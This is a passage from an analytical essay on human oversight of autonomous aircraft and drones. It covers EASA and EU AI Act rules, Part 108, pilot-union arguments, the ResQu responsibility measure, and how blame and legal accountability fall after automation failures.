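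Of these rules, those for the "specific" category come closest to addressing the break-even question, because the operator must justify the whole arrangement, with or without a pilot. But they don't require anyone to compare the accidents a pilot would prevent with those a pilot would cause.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also written AI guidance, which sorts systems by how much authority the person keeps. At level 1 the AI assists a person, and at level 2 the two work as a team. Level 3 includes systems in which a person steps in only after an alert, and systems that nobody supervises. EASA's 2024 concept paper and the formal version it proposed in November 2025 give detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. An aircraft that makes its own emergency decisions would probably belong in level 3, so the guidance doesn't yet settle what the aircraft's supervisor must be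 able to do.

Among these texts, Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit about human intervention. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The stated purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

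The Act became law in 2024, but Article 14 doesn't apply directly to drones. Lawmakers left drone design to aviation law and told the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI. The Commission could therefore adapt the duty of oversight to aircraft, including aircraft that would become unsafe if someone pressed the stop button.

Lawmakers evidently knew that oversight can fail, since they mention automation bias, but telling supervisors to be aware of a bias is a weak remedy. Manzey's participants looked at readings that contradicted the machine and still accepted its diagnosis. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works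 before they rely on it. Government decisions about benefits or bail differ from flying, but the same test would suit aviation, and none of the rules here includes it.

### Who wants the person to have more power?

Pilots' unions make the strongest claims for human intervention. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest airline pilots' union, argues in *Reduced Crew Operations* that technology cannot replace pilots. It cites the same 20% figure as Holbrook, but that figure doesn't show how many flights pilots saved.

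The unions' other arguments also count against remote supervisors. ALPA's *Single Pilot Operations Series* argues that a pilot in a remote location lacks the perspective the job requires. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, warns that delays in voice and data links could be catastrophic. Both unions were arguing for keeping pilots on airliners, but if a person on the ground is that badly placed to help, r is low, and requiring a remote supervisor for an aircraft with no cockpit would achieve little.

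In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight" Commercial Drones* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of American transport unions, asks the FAA to certify the remote pilots who supervise delivery drones to the same standard as commercial pilots. It considers the proposed five hours of supervised experience too little, because other commercial operations require at least 25. It also wants those hours to come from real commercial flights because, it argues, training never fully reproduces them.

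More experience would probably help a coordinator talk to controllers and choose landing sites. But twenty-five hours of uneventful flights would provide almost no practice in rescues, and simulator time might provide more. TTD makes a stronger argument when it objects that the FAA's reasoning leaves out the pilot's duties that remain on the ground.

Many drone operators also want people to keep control. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that industry groups and operators objected to the ban on manual control because it would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing services that rely on skilled pilots.

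DroneXL's *FAA forgot drone pilot in Part 108* (2025) presents an alternative in which drones on low-risk flights would not need the airworthiness approval that the FAA proposes, as long as a certified pilot remains in the loop. This makes sense for a simple drone whose reliability is unproven, because the pilot may well prevent more accidents than they cause. It is a poor argument for giving manual control to the supervisor of a drone that has already passed strict reliability tests.

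Wisk, by contrast, has supervisors give the aircraft instructions instead of flying it with a stick, and its argument about human error supports limiting what they can do. Yet it also promises human oversight of every flight. Since Wisk regards human error as the main danger, it must either think its limits make human supervision safe or have other reasons for keeping a supervisor.

These groups all have money at stake. Union members would have fewer jobs if aircraft needed fewer pilots, and companies would save money if each supervisor could oversee more aircraft. That is a reason to ask both sides for evidence, but it doesn't make either of them wrong.

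Some of the better evidence comes from a study EASA commissioned of airliner flights on which one pilot would rest while the other flew alone during the cruise. The study, published in 2025, concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe, in today's cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included fatigue, a pilot falling ill, grogginess after waking and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. US senators had asked the FAA to oppose the concept, according to ALPA (2025).

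The study shows that the safety case for flying with one pilot is incomplete, not that one pilot would be less safe. Crews also do many tasks in today's cockpits that an autonomous aircraft would do itself. But the point about cross-checking still applies to a supervisor who works alone.

### Reasons that don't depend on preventing accidents

Someone has to respond to air traffic controllers, who may give an instruction that the autonomy wasn't designed to handle. This is a strong reason to keep a person involved when a cargo plane lands at a busy airport, but a much weaker one for small drones. Under Part 108, the FAA would rely on private data services instead of controllers to keep the drones apart, although TTD worries that these services may not share information with controllers quickly enough.

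A person doesn't need full authority over the aircraft to talk to controllers, even at a busy airport. They could be allowed to enter a controller's instructions but not to overrule the autonomy's response to a fire warning. That would keep the benefit of having a person talk to controllers and remove many opportunities for human error.

Public acceptance is another reason. If passengers refuse to board an unsupervised air taxi, a supervisor may be worth the salary even without preventing any accidents. The supervisor could also provide a safety benefit that net safety leaves out, if those passengers would otherwise make a more dangerous journey by car.

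Passengers find a supervisor reassuring because they believe the supervisor protects them. A company that knew its supervisors caused more accidents than they prevented would mislead its customers by keeping those supervisors on. It could instead give passengers someone to talk to, who could explain a diversion or call an ambulance but could not steer the aircraft. Some people would still refuse to fly, but the company would be honest with those who did.

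Legal responsibility is the hardest reason to assess. Many people feel that a human should answer for a fatal decision, and the person with an override button seems the natural candidate. Whether that is fair depends partly on how much that person affects what happens.

### How much influence does the person have?

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer developed their ResQu model to measure this influence, which they call causal responsibility. It compares two amounts of uncertainty. The first is how uncertain an observer would be about the final action before knowing anything about the flight. The second is how much of that uncertainty would remain once the observer knew everything the automation had reported or recommended. Whatever remains must come from the person, so

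human responsibility = H(action, given the automation's output) / H(action)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The result runs from 0, when the automation fully determines the action, to 1, when knowing its output tells the observer nothing.

Suppose an autonomous system proposes one of two runways, choosing each equally often, and a supervisor must approve every choice. Formally, the supervisor decides where every aircraft lands. If the supervisor always approves, their responsibility is 0%. If they reverse one choice in 100 at random, it is about 8%, and if they reverse one in 1,000 at random, it is about 1%.

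The operator who should always obey the milk-container alert would also score 0. Douer and Meyer applied the model to autonomous weapons and found that a person's share is often low even when they have a major role. They conclude that a policy of "keeping humans in the loop" is misleading, because it doesn't establish whether those people affect anything.

In their later experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), the model predicted people's behaviour fairly well. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine to help them. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was best. A supervisor of very reliable software is in much the same position.

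The measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The supervisor who reverses one runway choice in 100 gets the same score whether the reversals avoid fuel trucks or send aircraft towards them. We can see the effect by applying the formula to the invented fleet, with "accident" or "no accident" as the outcome and what the autonomy would have done alone as its output:

| Accidents per million flights, autonomy alone | Supervisor's causal responsibility | Supervisor's net safety, per million flights |
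|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | +49 |
| 10 | 28% | +4 |
| 1 | 72% | −0.5 |

The supervisor's share rises as the autonomy improves because the supervisor causes a growing proportion of the remaining accidents. A regulator who demanded "meaningful" human influence and measured it by this share could reward harm. The measure is useful for detecting a supervisor whose role is only formal, but it can't replace counting rescues and errors.

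### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, who may have a formal role but little control, can absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators misjudged the situation and made it worse, and early accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish's cases show how operators can end up being blamed, but a few well-known accidents can't establish how often this happens.

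A later case is closer to the job of supervising aircraft. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to predict her path, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

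The driver shared the blame, because watching the road was the whole job. But Uber had designed that job and recently cut the crew from two people to one. The case supports Elish's warning that punishment may fall mainly on the supervisor even when investigators find that the company contributed.

### Is accountability a good enough reason to keep a supervisor?

Someone might want to keep a supervisor who adds no safety, so that a person can answer for each flight. If the supervisor neither prevents nor causes accidents, this costs only money. In the invented fleet, once the autonomy alone would have only one accident per million flights, keeping a supervisor for accountability would also cause one extra accident every two million flights.

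This arrangement also probably wouldn't provide much accountability. Blaming someone is usually fair only if they could have known what was happening and done something about it. A supervisor with 30 seconds to understand a strange fault, and 11 other drones to watch, often couldn't have done both. Punishing that person wouldn't improve the software, and the fear of punishment might make other supervisors intervene when they shouldn't.

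Supervisors should still answer for what they do control. One who watches a film during a shift, or knowingly sends a dangerous command, deserves blame. This justifies holding existing supervisors to account, but it doesn't justify creating the job.

The law can instead hold the operator or the maker responsible, and in several areas it already does. Airlines must compensate passengers injured on international flights, up to a set limit, even if nobody proves fault. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in a self-driving car from prosecution for how the car drives itself and places duties on the company behind the system. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must have laws that treat software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless.

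Part 108 would do something similar for drones. According to DroneXL, the FAA calls its approach a "corporate responsibility model" because it moves some duties from individuals to organisations. A named operations supervisor would still answer for the fleet and have final authority over the safety of every flight, without flying any of them. The supervisor could improve training, ground the aircraft or refuse a software update, all of which affect safety more than a hurried command during an emergency.

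A weakness of this reply is that companies can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held accountable. After the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, but prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Many of the victims' families found that outcome inadequate. But a supervisor on every flight wouldn't have made Boeing's managers easier to prosecute, and might have given the company someone else to blame.

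Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible executive, keep detailed flight records and require insurance, but a weak reason to let someone on the ground change a flight that would be safer without their intervention.
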